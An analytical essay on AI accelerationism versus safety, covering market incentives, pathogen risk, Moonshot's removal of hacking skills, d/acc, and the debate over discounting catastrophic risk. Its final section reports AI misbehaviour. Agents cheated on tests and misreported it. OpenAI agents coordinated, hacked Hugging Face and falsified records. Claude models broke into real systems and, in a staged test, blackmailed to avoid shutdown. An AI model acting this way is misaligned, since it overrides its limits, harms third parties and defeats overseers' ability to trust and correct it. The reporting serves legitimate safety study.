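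A balance also requires systems that are different enough to catch one another's mistakes. Even a large number of models on the market may not provide that variety. Nvidia's letter defends distillation, in which developers use one model's outputs to help train another, and models trained on the same model's outputs may well share its faults. Systems might also gain more by cooperating than by reporting one another, as companies in a price cartel do. Verdon hopes that trade will keep machines friendly to people, but machines that could do everything themselves would have less reason to keep a bargain than human traders, who need each other's work.

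Markets also give companies too little reason to prevent harms they won't have to pay for. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that competition, profit and speed push developers away from safety, and they accuse e/acc of "blind faith in markets". They want to replace an economy built around growth, but their criticism doesn't depend on that. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can't pay more than $10 billion, so even a perfect court system would leave it with too little reason to prevent the disaster. Competition makes this worse if customers can't tell a safe developer from a reckless one.

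### When attack is cheaper than defence

Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for the accelerationist plan. Suppose that N people are able to release one, and that each has a small, independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 such people and a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, the risk of an attack is about 1% a year. If AI gave the same ability to 100,000 people, the risk would be about 63%. These numbers are hypothetical, but the formula shows why good people with good AI may not balance bad people with good AI, since the number of good people doesn't appear in it. Good people can help by catching a plotter or limiting an outbreak, but they can't cancel an attack by outnumbering the attackers.

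Limiting an outbreak is slow because someone has to notice the disease, design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. AI can probably speed up the design a great deal, but it helps less with the other steps. Existing law doesn't help much either, because the threat of prison won't deter someone who is willing to die or expects never to be identified.

Accelerationists have some good replies. One is that a would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, and governments can control some of these, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. Such checks are still regulation, but they are much less intrusive than monitoring every computer. Another reply is that governments are not safe guardians of dangerous knowledge. The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing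 the treaty that banned it. This is a reason not to trust a state monopoly, but it doesn't make it safe to give everyone the same ability.

So the case for open release is good only where defenders can respond quickly. This suggests that developers should remove a few dangerous abilities before releasing a model openly, if they can do that without ruining it.

### Removing hacking skills from an open model

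The Chinese company Moonshot tried something like this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of trial-and-error training. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

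Moonshot tested the effect of the removals using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control by running code of its choice. A version trained without the removals succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version in 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, succeeded in only 33.3%. The removals therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

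Even K3 showed some hacking ability. When American and British government evaluators gave it access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports. The Decoder quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as calling the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Accelerationists can fairly point out that Moonshot filtered the data voluntarily and still produced a model nearly as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test. Filtering is also harder to undo than training a model to refuse harmful requests, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals fairly easily but would have to teach the model the missing skills. However, the filtering had only a small effect, probably because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A narrower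 subject, such as some parts of virology, might be easier to remove, though this experiment doesn't show whether it would be.

Competition weakens the safeguard further. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who wanted the strongest open model for this purpose could choose that one. Moonshot argues that releasing K3.1 Pro doesn't extend what AI can do in hacking, because the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open access helps people who check old code for flaws. These arguments are reasonable, but a hacker who can't get round a closed model's safeguards gains something from an open model, even a weaker one.

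### Choosing what to accelerate

Buterin shares the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power but doesn't trust the market to choose the right technologies. He points to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damaged it, and says no "techno-capital machine" would have done this by itself. His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and prefer those that don't hand control to a small elite.

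Clean indoor air is a good example. Better ventilation and filtering would slow the spread of an airborne disease without surveillance, whether the disease came from a laboratory or an animal. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) also lists open-source vaccines and Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts. The aim is to make society robust enough to stay safe without restricting people's freedom.

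Some defensive technology could attract private money. 80,000 Hours promoted a programme for such start-ups that pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. But a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet has few customers, so the most valuable defences may need public funding.

An accelerationist might ask who decides which technologies count as defensive. A program that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, as can much research on viruses. A government that chooses which technologies to support could also favour its friends. The objection is fair but weaker against subsidies than against bans, since funding one technology leaves people free to build another.

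It has more force against the emergency measure in Buterin's 2025 essay. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he proposes legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and also a global "soft pause", built into industrial hardware, that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. Someone would have to control that pause, and Buterin needs a very good answer about who, because Unchained quotes him criticising both e/acc and its opponents for plans that would give a few people "extreme and opaque power".

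Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that d/acc is too slow and too weak. Refitting the world's buildings takes decades, while AI improves within months, and a superintelligence might find kinds of attack nobody has prepared for. Buterin accepts part of this. He thinks AI could become the planet's new dominant species, and that in any competitive world, civilisations where humans "take a back seat" would outperform those that insist on human control. If he is right, Fisher's theorem is an argument against relying on competition, because selection would gradually remove the companies and countries that kept people in charge.

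## On what grounds do accelerationists discount catastrophic scenarios as speculative?

The value of safeguards depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Many accelerationists give the possibility little or no weight in decisions because they think the evidence for it is too weak. Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this case in June 2023, in an essay for a16z and an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast.

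### Whether AI needs motives to be dangerous

Andreessen calls the fear of AI a category error. He thinks evolution gave animals an urge to survive and compete, and that AI, which didn't evolve, has no goals and no reason to harm anyone. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of arguments on Fridman's podcast, records a more careful version of this argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. LeCun said that the desire to dominate comes naturally to social species, and that developers have good reasons to make their machines submissive instead.

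A system doesn't need feelings to have a goal in the sense that matters here. A chess program doesn't long for victory, but it picks the moves that lead to it. A toaster doesn't pick anything. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the safety advocates' reasoning. Almost any final goal gives a system grounds for adopting certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because it can't finish its task without them. Nobody has to build in an urge to survive. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.)

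This reply refutes the claim of a category error, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. Self-protection is useful to a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal, but it is an open question whether training produces such systems or can remove their tendency to protect themselves. LeCun's point about incentives helps address that question and may be right, whereas Andreessen tries to settle it by definition. His position is also harder to defend now that companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because an agent has to pursue a goal to be useful to a customer. He discusses agents enthusiastically in Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026).

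In its rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complains that only his remark about goals addresses the issue itself and that the rest is about the people who worry. That is slightly unfair, because he also asks a serious question about evidence.

### What a test would look like

Andreessen asks safety advocates what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. His questions reflect the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim has to rule something out. "AI will one day destroy humanity" rules out nothing, because it could still come true however long we survive. Survivors could refute a prediction with a date, but nobody would be left to confirm it. Survival wouldn't refute someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%.

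But the prediction rests on smaller claims that people can test. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues compare with Andreessen's, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of confinement or get past security measures. Experimenters can look for these abilities and for any inclination to use them, and they have already found some examples. If they consistently found none as systems became more capable, a reasonable safety advocate would have to lower their estimate of the risk, and Andreessen's criticism is fair against anyone who would refuse to do so.

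Falsifiability is also a standard for science, and governments can't rely only on settled science when they choose a policy. Engineers who assess a new type of nuclear reactor study each step that could lead to a meltdown, even though that type has never had one. Andreessen's question about the danger zone is the most useful of his three because answering it requires people to agree on warning signs in advance. Anyone who takes the question seriously has a reason to support testing new models before release, which many safety advocates also want.

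### The record of false alarms

People feared that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet would ruin society, and Andreessen thinks the alarm about AI is another moral panic. He accepts that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, but claims that it inflates the concern until nobody can think about it clearly. This history is a good reason for people to be suspicious of their own alarm.

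A collection of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and companies went on selling it for decades. To learn how often such warnings are wrong, we would need a list of all of them.

Even a perfect record would prove less than it seems to. Suppose that there have been 100 comparable technologies and none has wiped us out. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives

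(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1%

for the next one. Nobody thinks that radio had a 1% chance of ending humanity, but that is because we understand how radio works. Without similar knowledge about superintelligence, the record alone can't bring the estimate close to zero. The record was also bound to be perfect, because a technology that killed everyone would have left nobody to write its history.

### Brilliant but literal-minded

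On Fridman's podcast, Andreessen also argued that the scenarios contradict themselves, because they require a machine capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that it follows a rule blindly or malfunctions because of a bug. Koçak and colleagues list a fuller version of the objection. In it, people are brilliant enough to build an AI that cures cancer but too stupid to define its goal carefully, and the AI is clever enough to find the cure but can't see that killing the patients doesn't count.

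The objection works well against an old thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips turns the whole planet into paper clips. Today's language models usually interpret requests correctly, including the parts nobody spelled out. Swoboda and colleagues explain the problem of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A modern chatbot would probably have checked whether the wish should apply to food.

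Understanding an aim is different from sharing it, though. A tax lawyer can know what a legislature intended and still use a loophole. If developers reward a system for answers that people approve of, it may learn to seek approval even if it understands that the developers wanted honesty. The objection is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals, because if that were true, greater intelligence would not give it good ones.

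### The motives of those who warn

Andreessen questions his opponents' motives at length, though he says he would not normally do so. He claims that safety researchers are paid to be pessimists, that some AI developers exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem more important, and that "AI risk" has become an apocalyptic cult. He advises readers to watch what the worried developers do, because they keep building AI.

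Motives matter most when people offer only their authority, as when they quote a p(doom) without giving reasons. The evidence about those motives is mixed. Some executives who sign warnings may well hope to influence the rules. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures without the same interests also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They report that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year mainly so that he could speak freely. They also found no evidence for the related charge that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Developers who warn of the risk but keep building may sincerely believe that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped.

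### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton researchers who see AI as an ordinary technology, make a much better argument for discounting these scenarios, one that doesn't depend on what kind of technology AI is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't act on anybody's p(doom), because no known method can produce a trustworthy one.

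Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also calculate how much dust a large impact would throw up. AI risk depends on future inventions and politics, and nobody has comparable equations for either.

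The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. We might trust a forecaster who gives no reasons but has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different, and that the usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

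The published estimates differ as much as this argument would lead us to expect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, tried to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
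|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who estimated a median 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to AI Impacts' surveys, partly because the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

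They suspect that such figures are too high because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause among safety advocates. They also suggest that scoring rules encourage high estimates, since one popular rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the rule doesn't reward exaggeration. As they acknowledge in a note, a forecaster with a range of estimates does best under that rule by reporting the average.

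Even the choice of average can change a risk estimate severalfold. Someone who finds two models equally plausible, one with a 10% risk and the other with 0.1%, could report the ordinary mean of 5.05% or the geometric mean of 1%. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize contest, arrived at 1.6%, far below the contest's error bars of 7% to 35%, and stressed that means can mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But the ordinary mean is the right one for a decision based on expected value, because a 50% chance of being in the dangerous world matters even if the other world is safe.

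A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also argues that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid strike, the baseline is the chance of impact if nobody does anything. But people create the risk from AI, and companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a good product, so it is unclear how much protective effort a given p(doom) already assumes. A government needs to know how far a particular policy would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't provide that.

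### What follows from unreliable estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor add a principle from political philosophy, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open models takes something away from the people who use them, and it owes them a better justification than a guess. This is a fair demand, but governments sometimes have to act without good estimates of the risk. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals even though there had been no nuclear wars between superpowers from which to estimate the odds of one.

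The essay's argument doesn't support its prediction that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That can justify leaving people alone by default, but it isn't evidence that they are safe.

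In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses take decades to reorganise around a major invention and adopt it most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to as well as on its intelligence, so firms and regulators have many opportunities to limit it. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and take accidents, misuse and growing inequality more seriously. Their view is also a forecast, and it will look much weaker if companies quickly hand important decisions to AI agents.

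So they agree with accelerationists that governments shouldn't restrict AI development out of fear of extinction, but they have good reasons not to join e/acc. They see slow adoption in hospitals or power stations as a safeguard, and they want governments to adopt policies that would help whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible, such as AI incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

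### Three ways to discount a risk

A person who calls a danger speculative may treat its probability as zero, ignore it because its probability falls below some threshold, or refuse to act until there is evidence. These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 10,000.

| Rule | 5% chance of disaster | 0.5% chance of disaster |
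|---|---|---|
| Compare expected values | Act (expected loss 500) | Act (expected loss 50) |
| Treat the chance as zero | Don't act | Don't act |
| Ignore chances below 1% | Act | Don't act |
| Demand evidence first | Wait | Wait |

Treating the chance of disaster as zero makes sense only if disaster is impossible, as Andreessen implies by calling the idea a category error. Under Bayes' theorem, we revise a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects how well new evidence fits, and zero times anything is zero. Someone who really starts at zero would therefore not change their mind even if they saw a machine take over the world.

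Everyone sometimes ignores risks below some threshold of probability, because nobody could worry about every conceivable accident. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how we divide it up. A danger with a 0.2% chance of occurring each year is below a 1% threshold in any single year, but over 50 years the chance is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%, which is well above the threshold.

Demanding evidence of danger first is the most reasonable of the three grounds, and it has served engineers well. LeCun's example is the jet engine, which designers made safe through decades of improvements, without first working out a general principle of safety. This approach works if early failures are small enough to learn from. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written from the safety side, compare waiting for clear signs of danger to buying a fire extinguisher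 when the house is on fire. They add that working out how to make AI safe may take longer than building it.

The numbers show when waiting is wise. Let q be the chance that, if the disaster is coming, a clear warning arrives while the precaution still works. With a 5% risk, the expected cost of waiting is

0.05 × [10q + 10,000(1 − q)]

and this is less than 10, the cost of acting at once, only if q is above 98%. With a 0.5% risk, q has to be above about 80%. More expensive precautions make waiting more attractive. If the precaution cost 200 units, waiting would be better at the 5% risk whenever q was above 61%. So somebody who thinks that a pause in AI development would be ruinously expensive, and that trouble would show itself early, can reasonably want to wait without believing that the risk is tiny.

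### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Accelerationists sometimes reply that expected-value reasoning would justify basing policy on any sufficiently terrible story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky himself coined in 2007. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. Even if you think the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in a trillion, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet. He can offset any further doubt by promising to save more lives. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep the wallet, though philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

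Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguments about AI that count everyone who might ever live, because extinction then becomes so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

The AI experts' median estimate of 3% is slightly more than the chance of rolling a double six. With 8 billion people alive today, a 3% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 240 million lives, not counting future generations. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% means an expected loss of about 30 million.

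Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that nobody measured the 3%, and that the true figure might be one in a million. But doubt about an estimate doesn't reduce it by that much. If you are 90% sure that the risk is zero and 10% sure that the experts are right, you still face a risk of 0.3%. To get down to one in a million, you would have to be about 99.997% sure that the experts were wrong. The unreliability of forecasts can't justify such confidence, because an unreliable estimate may also be too low. A policy could still amount to a mugging if it was very expensive and its supporters couldn't show that it would reduce the risk.

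### Where the two sides part

The best attempt to identify what the two sides disagree about is a study by Koçak and colleagues, revised in September 2026. They took 491 of the first 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and used AI models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models independently divided the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. Each premise was a definition, a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, or a value judgement.

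This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, to check whether one person could hold both. They judged 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs incompatible, then searched those pairs for "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

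| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, a much larger share than they make up of what people said. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one before the damage was permanent. Research could narrow the dispute if most of it is like this.

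The figures of 87 and 106 are not poll results, because one host chose the guests, some guests contributed several conclusions, and many of the interviews predate ChatGPT. Most speakers never debated each other, and a real conversation might have removed some disagreements and created others. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they had already worked with the same 30 summaries in an earlier round. They also didn't check the later steps, in which the models located and classified the disagreements. In those steps, both models found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same point in the argument 60% of the time.

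The study acknowledges that its scheme has no category for disagreement over what counts as good enough evidence, a limit that matters especially for the discounting of catastrophic scenarios. The models found that Guillaume Verdon, e/acc's co-founder, and Nick Bostrom differed over whether risk estimates warrant action, and the study classed this as a disagreement about values. In the comparison of Andreessen and Yudkowsky, one of the two root disagreements is about whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content, which the study classed as a disagreement about facts. The study may therefore understate how much of the dispute is about standards of proof.

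### Forecasts of abundance and of Chinese dominance

Koçak and colleagues also found that, on any given topic, optimists and pessimists used forecasts in similar proportions, so the same demand for evidence applies to optimists. In his a16z essay, Andreessen predicts that if machines replaced all human labour, the result would be growth "far beyond any historical precedent", prices close to zero and a material utopia. He relies on history to dismiss the panic about AI, but sets it aside when he makes this prediction. His utopia has no reference class or agreed theory behind it either.

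The danger that Andreessen ranks highest, Chinese global dominance in AI, is also a forecast, although the Chinese government's surveillance of its own citizens is well documented. He wants the West to act on this forecast before anyone has proved it, yet he rejects the same precautionary reasoning when the danger is AI itself. His fear of China may be reasonable, but if it is, then a threat can influence policy without first passing a scientific test.

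Andreessen's more modest predictions are easier to believe. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that AI can save lives "if we let it". Expecting better diagnosis and new drugs requires much less speculation than expecting the end of scarcity, just as expecting AI-assisted fraud requires less than expecting extinction. Anyone who consistently discounted both extremes would hold a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Andreessen has moved partway toward that view. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that a world of 8 billion people is too messy to change as fast as utopians and doomers expect.

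Irreversibility is the one respectable reason to hold predictions of harm and benefit to different standards, and it favours caution. Society can usually still gain a delayed benefit later, though too late for those who die in the meantime, but nobody can undo an extinction. Accelerationists can reply that a government powerful enough to stop AI everywhere might also be permanent. That would be a grave loss, but the prediction that slowing AI leads to such a government is as speculative as many of the scenarios they dismiss.

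## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown about those scenarios so far?

In 2023, when Andreessen asked what would test the danger and how anyone would know it was near, safety advocates had little evidence to offer him. They have much more now. Nobody can safely test the whole scenario, but researchers can look for its parts. For AI to cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, AI systems would probably have to:

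- act against their instructions;
- coordinate with one another, unless a single system was powerful enough alone;
- gain access that nobody gave them;
- resist attempts to correct them or shut them down;
- cause harm on an enormous scale.

By December 2026, AI systems had disobeyed instructions, coordinated and broken into real organisations' computers. Most of the evidence of resistance to correction comes from staged tests, and no system acting on its own has caused harm anywhere near the scale of a catastrophe.

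### Cheating and other disobedience

The most common kind of disobedience is cheating on a task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The results varied enormously:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
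| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This is partly good news for accelerationists. The two lowest rates belong to two of the most capable models on the market, so cheating doesn't necessarily get worse as models improve. But even a low rate matters if an agent does many tasks. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The rate in ordinary work may well be lower than in scenarios designed to detect cheating.

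The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes another set of tests, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had five models from OpenAI and Anthropic look for hidden strings in simulated computer systems. Each task had clear rules, and all five models tried to get round them. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. UK AISI also asked models whether they had done anything prohibited. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but either way, asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out.

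Similar things happen outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions by its Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic calls the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, which seems fair. The cases are still worrying because in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

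METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 of those involved some deception as well as overreach. The list doesn't show how common this is, because it leaves out cases that nobody noticed or published.

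### How 1,200 agents came to cooperate

The best evidence on coordination comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

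OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents on a system they shared, and one of them set up a message board there. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

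The agents developed a universal cheat in only four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent the following days trying to fool this check. OpenAI had never implemented it, so the simple cheat would have worked.

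The agents' cooperation was quite sophisticated. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. The agents developed conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing risky ones, although these sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied.

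The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this research, as the agents looked for clues about how the scorer worked. On 11 July they ran their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They went ahead because it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

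Most of these agents ran on a model that the public has never used. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions for the investigation, and it could remove confidential details from the results. The investigators had six days on its premises and could not run the prototype themselves. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so their percentages are rough. The main events are much less doubtful, because the agents being investigated left an extensive record.

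### Aims that nobody gave them

The July incident is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim in his a16z essay that AI has no goals of its own. Nobody asked the agents to find one another, divide up the work or attack another company. OpenAI didn't know the agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

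Andreessen could answer that the agents only wanted a high score, a goal OpenAI gave them, and that everything else was a means to it. That is mostly true, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents hated people or wanted power for its own sake. But he would then be conceding the safety advocates' point about intermediate goals. His answer would also not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. Training had apparently given them a tendency to cooperate that went beyond the task, and nobody had planned this.

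The incident shows that machines can do damage without a desire to dominate, though it does not refute LeCun's narrower claim that they naturally lack that desire.

### Breaking into real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built each test, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact it was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

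Fortune (2026) reported that in the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. This was the only one of the three cases then known in which the model kept attacking after it had apparent evidence that the system was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry after reasoning at one point that it was still in a simulation.

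Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But its first search, of about 141,000, had missed one of the four cases, so the larger search may have missed something too.

Many security specialists find these incidents rather familiar. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats them mainly as failures of containment and thinks the outcome still depends on the established basics of computer security. An accelerationist could reasonably take the same view and conclude that developers need better-sealed test environments rather than a slower pace.

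This reading fits Anthropic's four cases well, since people had told Claude to attack and had accidentally put real targets within its reach. It is less convincing for the OpenAI agents, which recognised that they were going beyond their task. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute falls somewhere between the two. The institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, with Anthropic's usual hacking safeguards switched off, and asked it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

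Better containment would probably have prevented most of this. But customers want agents that can use the internet, their email and their bank accounts, and an agent without access to any of those is not much use to them.

### Resistance to correction

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, is the best-known evidence that a model might resist being replaced. In one of its scenarios, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the result shows that it was capable of blackmail but is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in normal use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour on the same tests.

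The July agents sometimes falsified the record of what they were doing, which is less dramatic but may matter more. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they saw were small trials and easy to notice, but they can't rule out others that were harder to spot. The agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But developers use the same records to supervise their models, so falsifying them makes supervision harder even when the agent isn't trying to deceive a human.

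The incident was a weak test of whether agents would resist being switched off. A large share of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI says the agents' intrusion into its own systems continued after that, but the investigation didn't cover this.

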